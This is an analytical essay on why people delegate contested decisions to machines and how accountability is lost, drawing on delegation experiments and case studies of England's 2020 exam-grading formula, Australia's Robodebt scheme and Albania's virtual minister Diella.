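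The psychologist Albert Bandura explained how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without condemning themselves. One way is to displace responsibility, by seeing what they do as an authority's order rather than their own act. The usual illustration is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful and dangerous electric shocks while an experimenter told them to go on. People who follow a ranking program may not feel the same relief, because the program cannot accept responsibility, whereas the human experimenter could say that he did.

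### Passing on an unfair choice

Economists have measured how much blame a person can avoid by delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could split the points equally, or take nine, give nine to player B and leave one each for the other two players, the receivers. In some sessions A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. In some, one receiver, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

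Only 17% of the A players delegated when the receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. B had no better information than A and the same money at stake, so the experiment removed most of the usual reasons for delegating. Each version had only about 35 A players, but the difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of picking the unequal split. The table gives the average points that receivers took from A and B after an unequal split.

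| Version | Who chose the unequal split | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could delegate to B | A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A could delegate to B | B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could delegate to the die | A | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A could delegate to the die | The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A player who delegated to B escaped most of the punishment, although he could have chosen the equal split himself. Delegating also paid better on average than making either choice himself. When other students played the game ten times, they delegated more often in the later rounds, and the receivers did not become harsher towards them.

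The die is the closest thing in this experiment to the housing committee's program, since it has no interests and nobody can punish it. Delegating to the die protected A, though much less than delegating to B did. In the die version, 39% of A players delegated, and the gap between this and 56% could easily be chance.

Someone who hands an unfair choice to a person who will profit from it deserves blame, but the receivers mostly excuse him.

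Mary Steffel and colleagues studied milder choices. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes an experiment in which participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or for their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially if all the hotels had only two stars. Across this and other situations, such as ordering meals, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

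A further experiment separated fear of blame from the feeling of responsibility. Some participants were told that the boss would know who had booked the room, and others that the boss would not. People delegated more when the boss would know, so blame mattered. But even when the boss would not know, participants delegated more than people booking for themselves. Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility*, concludes that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate.

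People generally preferred to delegate to an expert, but when all the options were bad, they would also delegate to a coworker who knew nothing about the matter. They delegated less if they would still be officially responsible for the result. Someone who simply wanted a better decision would care a good deal about expertise and less about who was officially responsible, so these results are probably the best evidence that critics have.

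But the same research gives a reason to doubt that the finding extends to machines. Participants avoided delegating to people below them in rank because they expected to be blamed anyway. They also did not turn to coin flips or delays the way they turned to delegation, since neither relieves anyone of responsibility. The housing program is more like a coin than an office manager, unless people come to treat it as an expert with its own standing.

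Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, found a similar pattern in choices that affected mainly the chooser. In eight experiments, people handed difficult choices to someone else regardless of whether the choice was important or the other person was an expert. Expected disappointment and expected regret both played a part, but only expected regret led directly to delegating. A bad meal is disappointing no matter who ordered it, but a person regrets it only if she ordered it herself.

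### Whether a machine can take the blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested delegation to a machine with 149 participants at a German university. Each had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Another participant's payment would then depend on one answer, and the solver could use her own answers or a delegate's. For some people the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could afterwards raise or lower the pay of the person who had decided for them by up to four euros.

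Participants treated someone whose human delegate had failed about the same as someone who had failed by herself. They were kinder when the failed delegate was an algorithm, giving the delegator about €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for someone who had failed alone. This suggests that people can be judged less harshly for a failure if they delegate to a machine. However, the result was only just statistically significant, and it came from comparing delegating with not delegating within the machine group. A direct comparison of machine and human delegates would have been more convincing.

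The participants did not exploit the advantage. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The best predictor of delegating was how many puzzles participants thought they had got wrong. So they delegated when they expected the delegate to do better, which counts against the fourth premise in this setting. But a puzzle has a right answer, and people may behave differently when choosing which family gets a flat.

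*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), however, found that people saw selfish decision-makers as more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, though they punished both equally. The AI in this experiment only gave advice, whereas participants in Feier and colleagues' study let an algorithm's answer replace their own. A committee that wanted to avoid blame would therefore do better to describe its program as an arbiter than as an adviser.

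In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 participants a moral choice with no right answer. Participants could send $5 to a charity that would protect one child with a mosquito net, or $7 to a charity that would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers carried out one decision in ten with real money. Participants could also delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group, but they would then never learn which charity got the donation.

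In both studies, most people kept the decision, but they were more likely to delegate it to an AI than to a person. In the first study, with 800 people, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

The reasons people gave in the first study are harder to reconcile with the critics' account. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility and only 4% expected a better decision, compared with 19% and 44% among those who chose the AI. But many more people delegated to the AI, so the numbers who wanted to hand over responsibility were almost equal, at 12 for a person and 13 for the AI. Nearly all of the difference in total delegations came from people who said the AI would decide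 better or gave some other reason.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence was partly an excuse. In the second study, they asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, the AI's ability to make such decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. People apparently thought slightly better of the AI when they could hand it a real decision. Because participants were randomly assigned to these choices, earlier attitudes cannot easily explain the difference. The difference is small, though, and both ratings are below the middle of the scale.

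Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants reported die rolls and could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules, and to about 50% when they chose the examples it would learn from. When they only set the machine a goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, more than 80% cheated, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

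The more vaguely people could instruct the machine, the more easily they could deny having asked it to lie. Yet cheating increased even when the researchers made people delegate, so those participants cannot have turned to the machine out of a wish to escape judgement. They found an excuse in a tool they had been given. A housing committee that bought its program for good reasons could likewise come to use it as an excuse.

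### Distrust, weariness and equal treatment

Mrs Osei's motive appears in a 2026 opinion piece on Lidovky.cz, a Czech news site, which presents government by AI as an intellectual game. The writer complains about politicians who promised not to raise taxes and then did, and about waiting nearly half a year for a court to write three sentences. An AI, he argues, would not forget its promises, seek re-election or find well-paid board seats for its friends. He asks who would set its rules and suggests the voters, but he ultimately rejects government by AI because he thinks politics is also a clash of values. He objects that politicians and courts fail to do their jobs, and nothing in his complaint suggests that he wants to avoid his own work.

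Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues found in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) that many people share his view of human officials. In one of their five studies, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to profits and had appointed either an AI or a human executive to make sure it followed ethical rules. On a seven-point scale, participants' suspicion that the overseer had ulterior motives averaged 4.36 for the executive and 3.02 for the AI. They also judged the AI's role more appropriate and were more willing to use the bank when the AI was the overseer.

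The researchers then tried to show that these suspicions caused the preference. In another study, they told some participants that the overseer, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If people preferred the AI because they thought it had no such motives, this information should have removed the preference, but the AI's small advantage stayed the same. This might be because participants still suspected the human more, or they may have preferred the AI for some other reason.

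Weariness is a simpler motive. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and let them choose or leave the choice to someone else. People were more willing to give up the choice when they were required to consider the options. Members of a housing committee who have read ninety files on families in damp flats might want a program to decide for much the same reason, and could still be willing to defend its list in public.

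Weariness and blame-shifting are hard to tell apart by watching what people do. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) describe an experiment with about 800 investors, designed to distinguish four motives for delegating. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivial choices, and the researchers think this suggests that blame-shifting plays a major role. More people delegated when the choices were complex, which fits weariness better. People might also delegate trivial choices out of boredom or curiosity, so the case for blame-shifting depends partly on ruling out other explanations.

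A wish for equal treatment is a separate motive. Even if the committee's members are honest, hard-working and willing to answer for their choices, a family may want them to apply the same rule to everyone. Two conscientious members can disagree about the same file, and a family may object that it is unfair for its place on the list to depend on which of them reads it.

### What people tell pollsters

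Most surveys measure whether people would accept being governed by a machine. In 2019, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain reported that a quarter of the Europeans it surveyed favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were opposed.

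Neither of these figures shows why people answered as they did. A Spaniard angry about corruption could have given the same answer as one who found politics exhausting. The 2021 question also combined two proposals, so a respondent who wanted fewer politicians had to accept the algorithm as well. Newspapers nevertheless often treated the figures as a sign that people were ready for machine government.

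More recent results look less favourable to machine rule. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blog post written as an interview with the chatbot Claude, discusses a poll by the American firm Blue Rose Research. Two thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", with every comfort but little control. According to one of the chatbot's replies, six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. These figures are second-hand, and the comparison with dogs is likely to put people off. If they are roughly right, though, most people do not want to give up control even on generous terms, which is hard to reconcile with Fromm's idea of a widespread flight from freedom.

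Experiments have often found that people are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported this aversion in 2018 for decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary of the work, the aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. It came from a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, and keeping a human in charge reduced it.

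Aversion depends on the job people expect the machine to do. In their last study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers favoured the AI. The average was 46.9 when the company needed someone to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it needed someone to decide what the rules should be. Both are below the midpoint, so on average people leaned towards the human even for enforcement.

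About a third of those who considered having an AI enforce rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives. Among those who considered having it make the rules, only 18% mentioned this, and about half said that moral questions need a human being. This pattern fits distrust of people's motives much better than a wish to escape moral judgement. Someone with that wish would presumably be most eager to hand over the hardest part, deciding what the rules should be.

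The donation experiment seems to conflict with these findings, since its participants preferred an AI to a person for a moral choice. But they were making the decision themselves, whereas participants in the other studies were mostly judging from outside. Hüholt and Szech also cite a study of a hypothetical decision about layoffs, in which interviews suggested that relief from responsibility was the main reason for delegating to AI. In some versions, the people affected by the layoffs preferred a human. People may therefore dislike machine judgement in general and still find it convenient when they bear the burden of deciding. A family on the waiting list could fairly object to a committee that used a machine for that convenience.

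### How to tell escape from distrust

Changing the situation and seeing whether the committee members' support for the program changes would be more informative than asking them why they want it. Their answers would not be conclusive, because few people admit to wanting an excuse, and some may not know that they want one.

| Change | If they want to escape | If they distrust the present system |
|---|---|---|
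| A named member must defend the program's list in public | Support falls | Support holds or rises |
| An audit shows that past allocations were honest and fair | Support holds | Support falls |
| Tests show that the program makes many mistakes | Support holds | Support falls |

Requiring a committee member to defend the list would be the most revealing change. Suppose that 70% of members across many councils support such a program when nobody has to defend its results, and 30% do when one of them must. Most of the support would then seem to depend on nobody having to defend the results. Steffel's participants likewise avoided delegating choices for which they would remain officially responsible.

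A fall in support would not be conclusive, because a careful member might refuse to defend a list that she did not understand. To distinguish her from a member who wants an excuse, researchers could offer some councils a program that independent experts had tested thoroughly. Only the careful member would then agree to defend it. Whether people want accuracy also helps to distinguish the two motives. The puzzle-solvers in Feier and colleagues' experiment delegated when they doubted their own answers, which suggests that they wanted accuracy. The people who passed bad choices to an ignorant coworker do not seem to have wanted it.

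Testing for other motives would require different changes. If the members are only tired, a shorter list of files should reduce their enthusiasm for the program. If they want equal treatment, they should lose interest once they learn that staff can adjust its results for particular families. Members probably have mixed motives, and one who wants both fairness and a quiet life might not know which matters more to her.

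### A bad motive and a good program

Even if the tests show that the committee mainly wants to avoid blame, the program might still be good. If it houses families in greater need and treats identical applications alike, those families are better off whatever the members' motives. It would be a mistake to reject the program because of who supports it and why. Likewise, Mrs Osei's reasonable distrust of the committee does not make the program accurate or fair.

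Opponents can have bad motives too. A council member might vote against the program because it would stop her from helping her friends, and still be right that it ignores families who share a flat with relatives. Her motive has no bearing on whether that objection is true, so the council should check it.

Motive is more useful for predicting how people will use a machine. A committee that wants an excuse has reason to choose a program nobody can understand, test it lightly and keep few records. It also has reason to give the program a vague aim, as the participants did when they set a goal and let the machine lie for them. If the members told it to reduce complaints, for instance, it might learn to favour families who complain a lot, and the members could truthfully say they had never asked for that.

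Someone who suspects the committee of wanting an excuse can therefore ask for safeguards without proving the suspicion. Before the council buys the program, she can ask the members to state its aim in writing, publish independent test results and name the person who will explain its list to families. A committee that distrusts its own consistency, or is merely tired, would lose little by agreeing. If the members refuse all three requests and give no reason, that would be some evidence that they want an excuse, and families would have good grounds to oppose the purchase.

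## How accountability is lost when an institution says the computer decided

An institution can stop answering for its decisions even if nobody in it was looking for an excuse. The second half of the critics' third premise is that once people hand a dispute to a machine, others can no longer hold them accountable for the result. Governments have relied on automated decisions often enough to test this claim against real cases.

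### From a contested choice to a closed counter

Accountability usually disappears in four steps:

1. Ministers or managers face a contested choice and turn it into a target, such as saving a certain sum.
2. Specialists turn the target into a rule that a computer can apply.
3. Officials apply the output, often without any power to change it.
4. The person affected complains, and finds that nobody she can reach is able to alter the decision.

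Everyone involved may be telling the truth. The clerk can't change the result, the specialists didn't choose the target, and the minister has never heard of the person complaining.

Hannah Arendt described this loss of accountability before most offices had computers. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical kind of rule, because no one is left who can be asked to answer for what is done. She had already warned in *The Human Condition* (1958) that rule by nobody is not the same as no rule, since people still have to obey.

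In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability that computers add. First, so many people build and run a system that no single person seems to have caused the harm, which she called the problem of many hands. Second, people treat bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. Third, they blame the computer itself. Fourth, companies claim the rights of ownership over software but disclaim liability for what it does.

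In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies coined the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who could act on them. For example, an airline cancels a flight and leaves a gate attendant to face the passengers. They can shout at her, but she did not cancel the flight and cannot restore it, and their complaints never reach the managers who wrote the policy.

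Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the similar term "ethics sinks" and deny that AI makes them unavoidable. They start from Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials give up most of their personal discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain is legitimate in a democracy only if the chain of responsibility reaches elected representatives. On this view, a clerk does nothing wrong by applying a rule she did not write, and if the chain stops with her or her computer, the fault lies with whoever designed the institution that way.

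### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. They included A levels, which most students take at 18 and which decide many university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked every school for the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject and a ranking of the students in that subject from strongest to weakest.

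The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that using them would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict.

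Ofqual therefore predicted the spread of grades in each school. For each grade, it estimated the share of students who would reach that grade or better:

prediction = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's students in that subject who reached the grade in the previous three years.
- p is the share of those past students who would have reached it if they had done as well as students nationally with similar earlier exam results.
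- q is the same estimate for this year's students.
- r is the share of students whose earlier results the exam boards could trace, in past years or this year, whichever is lower.

The formula starts from the school's record and adjusts it if this year's class did better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes did. The adjustment shrinks when many earlier results are missing, and if all of them are missing (r is zero), the prediction is based only on the school's record. The formula does not use the grades that teachers submitted.

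Suppose a school enters 20 students for history, and r is 0.8.

| Grade or better | c | p | q | Prediction | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1.6% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 15% | 20% | 14% | 3 |
| B | 35% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 9 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 75% | 74% | 15 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 95% | 94% | 19 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The exam boards would then assign grades by going down the teachers' ranking. The first three students would get an A, the next six a B, the next six a C, the next four a D, and the last an E. Even if the teachers thought that everyone deserved at least a D, the student in twentieth place would get an E.

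Leila is ranked first, and her teachers gave her an A*. But nobody at her school has earned an A* in three years, and the prediction for A* would have to reach 2.5% to round up to one student in 20. Her own earlier results add little to it. In the national table that Ofqual used to illustrate the method, even students in the top tenth by earlier results had only a 36.1% chance of an A*. One such student in a class of 20 adds about 1.8 percentage points to q, or 1.4 after multiplying by r.

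In the last stage, the boards spaced students out by rank on a notional scale with 100 marks for each grade. An A started at 500 and an A* at 600. Leila's position within the A grade was (0.14 − 0.025) ÷ (0.14 − 0.016), or about 0.93, so her mark was 593. The boards then moved the grade boundaries for the whole country to fit a national prediction. If the A* boundary fell by seven marks, Leila would get her A* after all, although nobody had marked a paper of hers.

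Ofqual made an exception for small classes because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of students. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current entry and past data, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' generous grading. In Latin, 72.4% of schools and colleges had small groups, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9.1% and 0.2 points. Small classes are also common in fee-paying schools. Newspapers reported that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 points at those schools, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

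When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades (about 281,000) were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. Another 58.7% were unchanged and 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, and Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. In tests on the 2019 results, which assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, though a student can lose her university place over one grade.

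### Whose choice the "mutant algorithm" was

Ministers had made the main political choice before Ofqual wrote the formula. On 23 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years, and on 3 April he issued a formal direction to Ofqual. The government could instead have accepted a year of unusually high grades and paid for more university places, for example. Once ministers had ruled this out and teachers had submitted generous grades, any method would have had to lower a great many of them. Ofqual calls the gap between the two sets of results "inevitable".

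Ofqual chose who would bear the grade reductions. By relying on each school's past results, it put the risk on able students at schools where few had done well before. It had reasons for using this model, including its accuracy in tests, but it was still choosing one kind of error over another.

Leila would have had little chance of getting her grade changed. Students could not challenge their teachers' ranking, and only schools could appeal against the calculation, and only on narrow grounds. Her school could truthfully say that it had recommended an A*, and the exam board could truthfully say that it had followed Ofqual's rules.

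Students protested outside the Department for Education, and lawyers prepared legal challenges. The government gave way on 17 August, according to the notice that replaced Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

On 26 August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase suggests that the formula had escaped its makers' control, but overall results had stayed fairly close to the previous year's, as ministers had asked. The share of grades at A and above rose by 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual had described even the large rises in subjects with small classes as the approach "operating as intended". Johnson was blaming the computer, which is Nissenbaum's third barrier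 to accountability, for a result that followed largely from his own government's target. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before, while Williamson stayed in his post for another year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a very simple program can do. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the program to claim back welfare payments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

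Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the program treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work and bills her for benefits she was entitled to. She can clear the debt only by proving what she earned, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

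The scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion in this way from some 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals later ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. This was an accountability sink in Davies's sense, because even successful complaints did not change the rule. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court case in November 2019, in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

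The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who had proposed the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the law needed to change. Morrison rejected this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and had stayed silent. It referred several people for possible civil or criminal action in a chapter that it asked the government to keep sealed.

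The warnings were on file and the arithmetic was easy to check, so this was not a responsibility gap. But for four years, nobody with the power to stop the scheme needed to listen to the people it had billed.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a software system shown as an avatar in traditional dress, as the cabinet's minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but his government gave no details of how people would supervise it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes his argument that Diella "has no personal interests". This argument does not cover the interests of the people who build and run the software.

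The National Agency for the Information Society built Diella, Albania's AI minister, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Tirana Times (2025) reported in December that anti-corruption prosecutors had obtained house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy, whom they suspected of belonging to a criminal group that rigged tenders. Koha's *Shqiperia krijoi Diellen per ta luftuar korrupsionin* notes that the same agency controls the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the investigation was continuing and nobody had been indicted. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under suspicion. The allegations may turn out to be false, but they show why a machine with nothing to gain cannot by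 itself guarantee an honest tender, since people still have to write the specifications, enter the bids and maintain the code.

Diella's work has been much more modest than its title. In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama denies that Diella is inactive. He says experts have written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system, the World Bank has approved them, and the government is ready to start building the system. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that in March he set 2027 as the completion date for the reform.

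By mid-November 2026, Diella was presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes the AI's planned tasks as analysing risk, preparing documents and keeping a virtual file on each business so that bidders need not collect paperwork. These are the tasks of an adviser or a clerk. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand and that it will not be "closed off on Diella's screen". None of these reports suggests that Diella has yet awarded a contract.

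It is less clear who will sign the awards once the system works. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he is legally answerable for Diella in general. But a losing bidder needs to know which official is responsible for her tender. Rama told reporters that ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders, because a central purchasing body is taking them over. This could reduce corruption, since ministers with no role in tenders can't take bribes to influence them, but it also removes the person whom parliament would normally question about a tender.

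Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can hold something accountable only if it is "addressable", meaning that people can identify it and make it face consequences. Diella is easy to identify because it has a name, a face and a job title, but nobody can fine, demote or embarrass it. Schmitz and Bryson point out that the discipline of a civil service depends on officials who care about such penalties. If parliament dismissed Diella after a corrupt award, the software would lose nothing, and the people who prepared the award might keep their jobs.

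### The person put there to check

The usual remedy is to require a person to approve the machine's output before it takes effect. Supporters hope that this "human in the loop" will catch errors and that someone will be answerable for the decision. But she can miss an error and still take the blame for it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

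Suppose a welfare officer must approve 200 automated debt notices in a seven-hour day. She has about two minutes for each, sees only the total owed, and must justify each rejection in writing. If she approves a false debt, her signature is on it. An inquiry could easily conclude that she was careless and hold her responsible, even though her managers had made care impossible.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. People are poor at judging when an algorithm has made a mistake, and they often defer to it when it is wrong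 and overrule it when it is right. He also argued that such policies make matters worse, because the presence of a person reassures the public and gives agencies and vendors cover to use faulty systems. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before officials start working with it.

Green's evidence counts most against reviewers who see one case at a time, and less against those who can look for patterns across thousands of cases or who have information the program lacks. A history teacher who knows that Leila is exceptional has such information, and a procedure that let her submit evidence to someone with authority to change the grade might well have helped. But England's exam system already involved people. When the data protection regulator looked into the grades, Ofqual said it had made no automated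 decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Yet no teacher could have raised Leila's grade.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation addresses the same problem by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision, but the institution must then protect the person's interests, typically by letting her reach a human being and contest the result.

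An institution might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Britain has moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more decisions without human involvement, provided that people are told about them and can obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome.

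The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including grading students and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can supervise them and stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much. Institutions that use them must assign supervisors with the necessary training and authority. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role. Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027.

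The Act would have done less than one might expect in these three cases. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's division by 26, and perhaps not Ofqual's formula either. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention procurement, although MIR Online says the Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk. In any case, the Act does not yet bind Albania, which is still a candidate for EU membership.

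Ordinary public law may matter more. Robodebt ended because a court could ask whether a statute allowed the government to claim the money. Answering that question took no special knowledge of computers, and the question would have been the same if clerks had averaged people's income by hand.

### How people got an answer, and where no machine was involved

People in England, Australia and Albania have identified the individuals behind computer systems, so the critics' premise is too strong if it means that nobody can ever hold decision-makers to account. English students overturned their grades in four days. Australians obtained a court ruling, repayments and a public inquiry that questioned a former prime minister. Albanian prosecutors are investigating the officials behind the virtual minister.

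England probably responded faster than Australia because Ofqual's formula affected hundreds of thousands of students on the same morning, many of them with parents and teachers who knew how to complain, and the university term was about to begin. Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years. Many were poor, some were ill, and each had reason to think the mistake might be their own. An accountability sink works best when the people it affects don't know about one another. The Australian inquiry came too late for some of them. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

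Defenders of machines can fairly add that human institutions fail in the same way. Davies describes 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. The airline's staff put them in a shredder because that was the procedure and nobody at the airport had authority to do anything else.

Britain's Windrush scandal followed all four steps without an algorithm at its centre. Ministers wanted to reduce illegal immigration, and the Home Office set targets for removing people. Officials demanded documents for each year of residence from people who had come legally from the Caribbean as children decades earlier. The department had destroyed their arrival records. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some were deported. They dealt with human officials throughout, but this rarely helped. As in Australia, an official inquiry established what had gone wrong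 only after journalists and campaigners had exposed the problem.

There are still two reasons to think automation makes the problem worse. The first is scale. The Australian government had used income averaging before Robodebt, but officers checked cases individually. Automation took the agency from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than its officers could have examined. The second is uniformity. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another. One follows the manual, another bends it for a family in trouble, and a third complains to a newspaper. An applicant refused by one official in the Windrush cases might in principle have met a kinder one, but the Robodebt program, which divided income by 26, would have calculated the same debt however many times it ran.

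This variety also means that a family's treatment may depend on who happens to be at the counter. Automation can also make an institution easier to question. A program can record every input and every change to its rules, which few human offices manage, and Schmitz and Bryson argue that governments should buy AI for this purpose. Ofqual published its formula in enough detail for any student to see why her school's history counted against her, but it did so on the day the results came out, when she could no longer affect the choice of rule.

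## Technocracy, and the charge that the appeal repeats it

Critics who call the appeal to the machine technocratic think its supporters have only replaced one kind of expert with another. Whether this is fair depends on what technocracy is, and on whether someone who prefers a machine to a government minister must share technocrats' beliefs.

### Who divides the river

Suppose a region in drought must divide a river between farms, towns and a wetland where rare birds breed. Hydrologists can estimate how much water will arrive in August and how much each crop needs. If they report this to an elected assembly, which then divides the water, they are giving expert advice. If officials divide the water by a formula that the assembly has passed, the region has a bureaucracy. The officials' authority comes from the law, and they may know little about rivers.

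The arrangement becomes a technocracy if the hydrologists divide the water themselves, claiming that their knowledge of rivers lets them work out the correct division. Technocracy requires both the power to decide and the claim to know the correct answer. A general who seizes the dam without claiming to know the answer is not a technocrat, and neither is a hydrologist who is certain of the answer but leaves the decision to the assembly.

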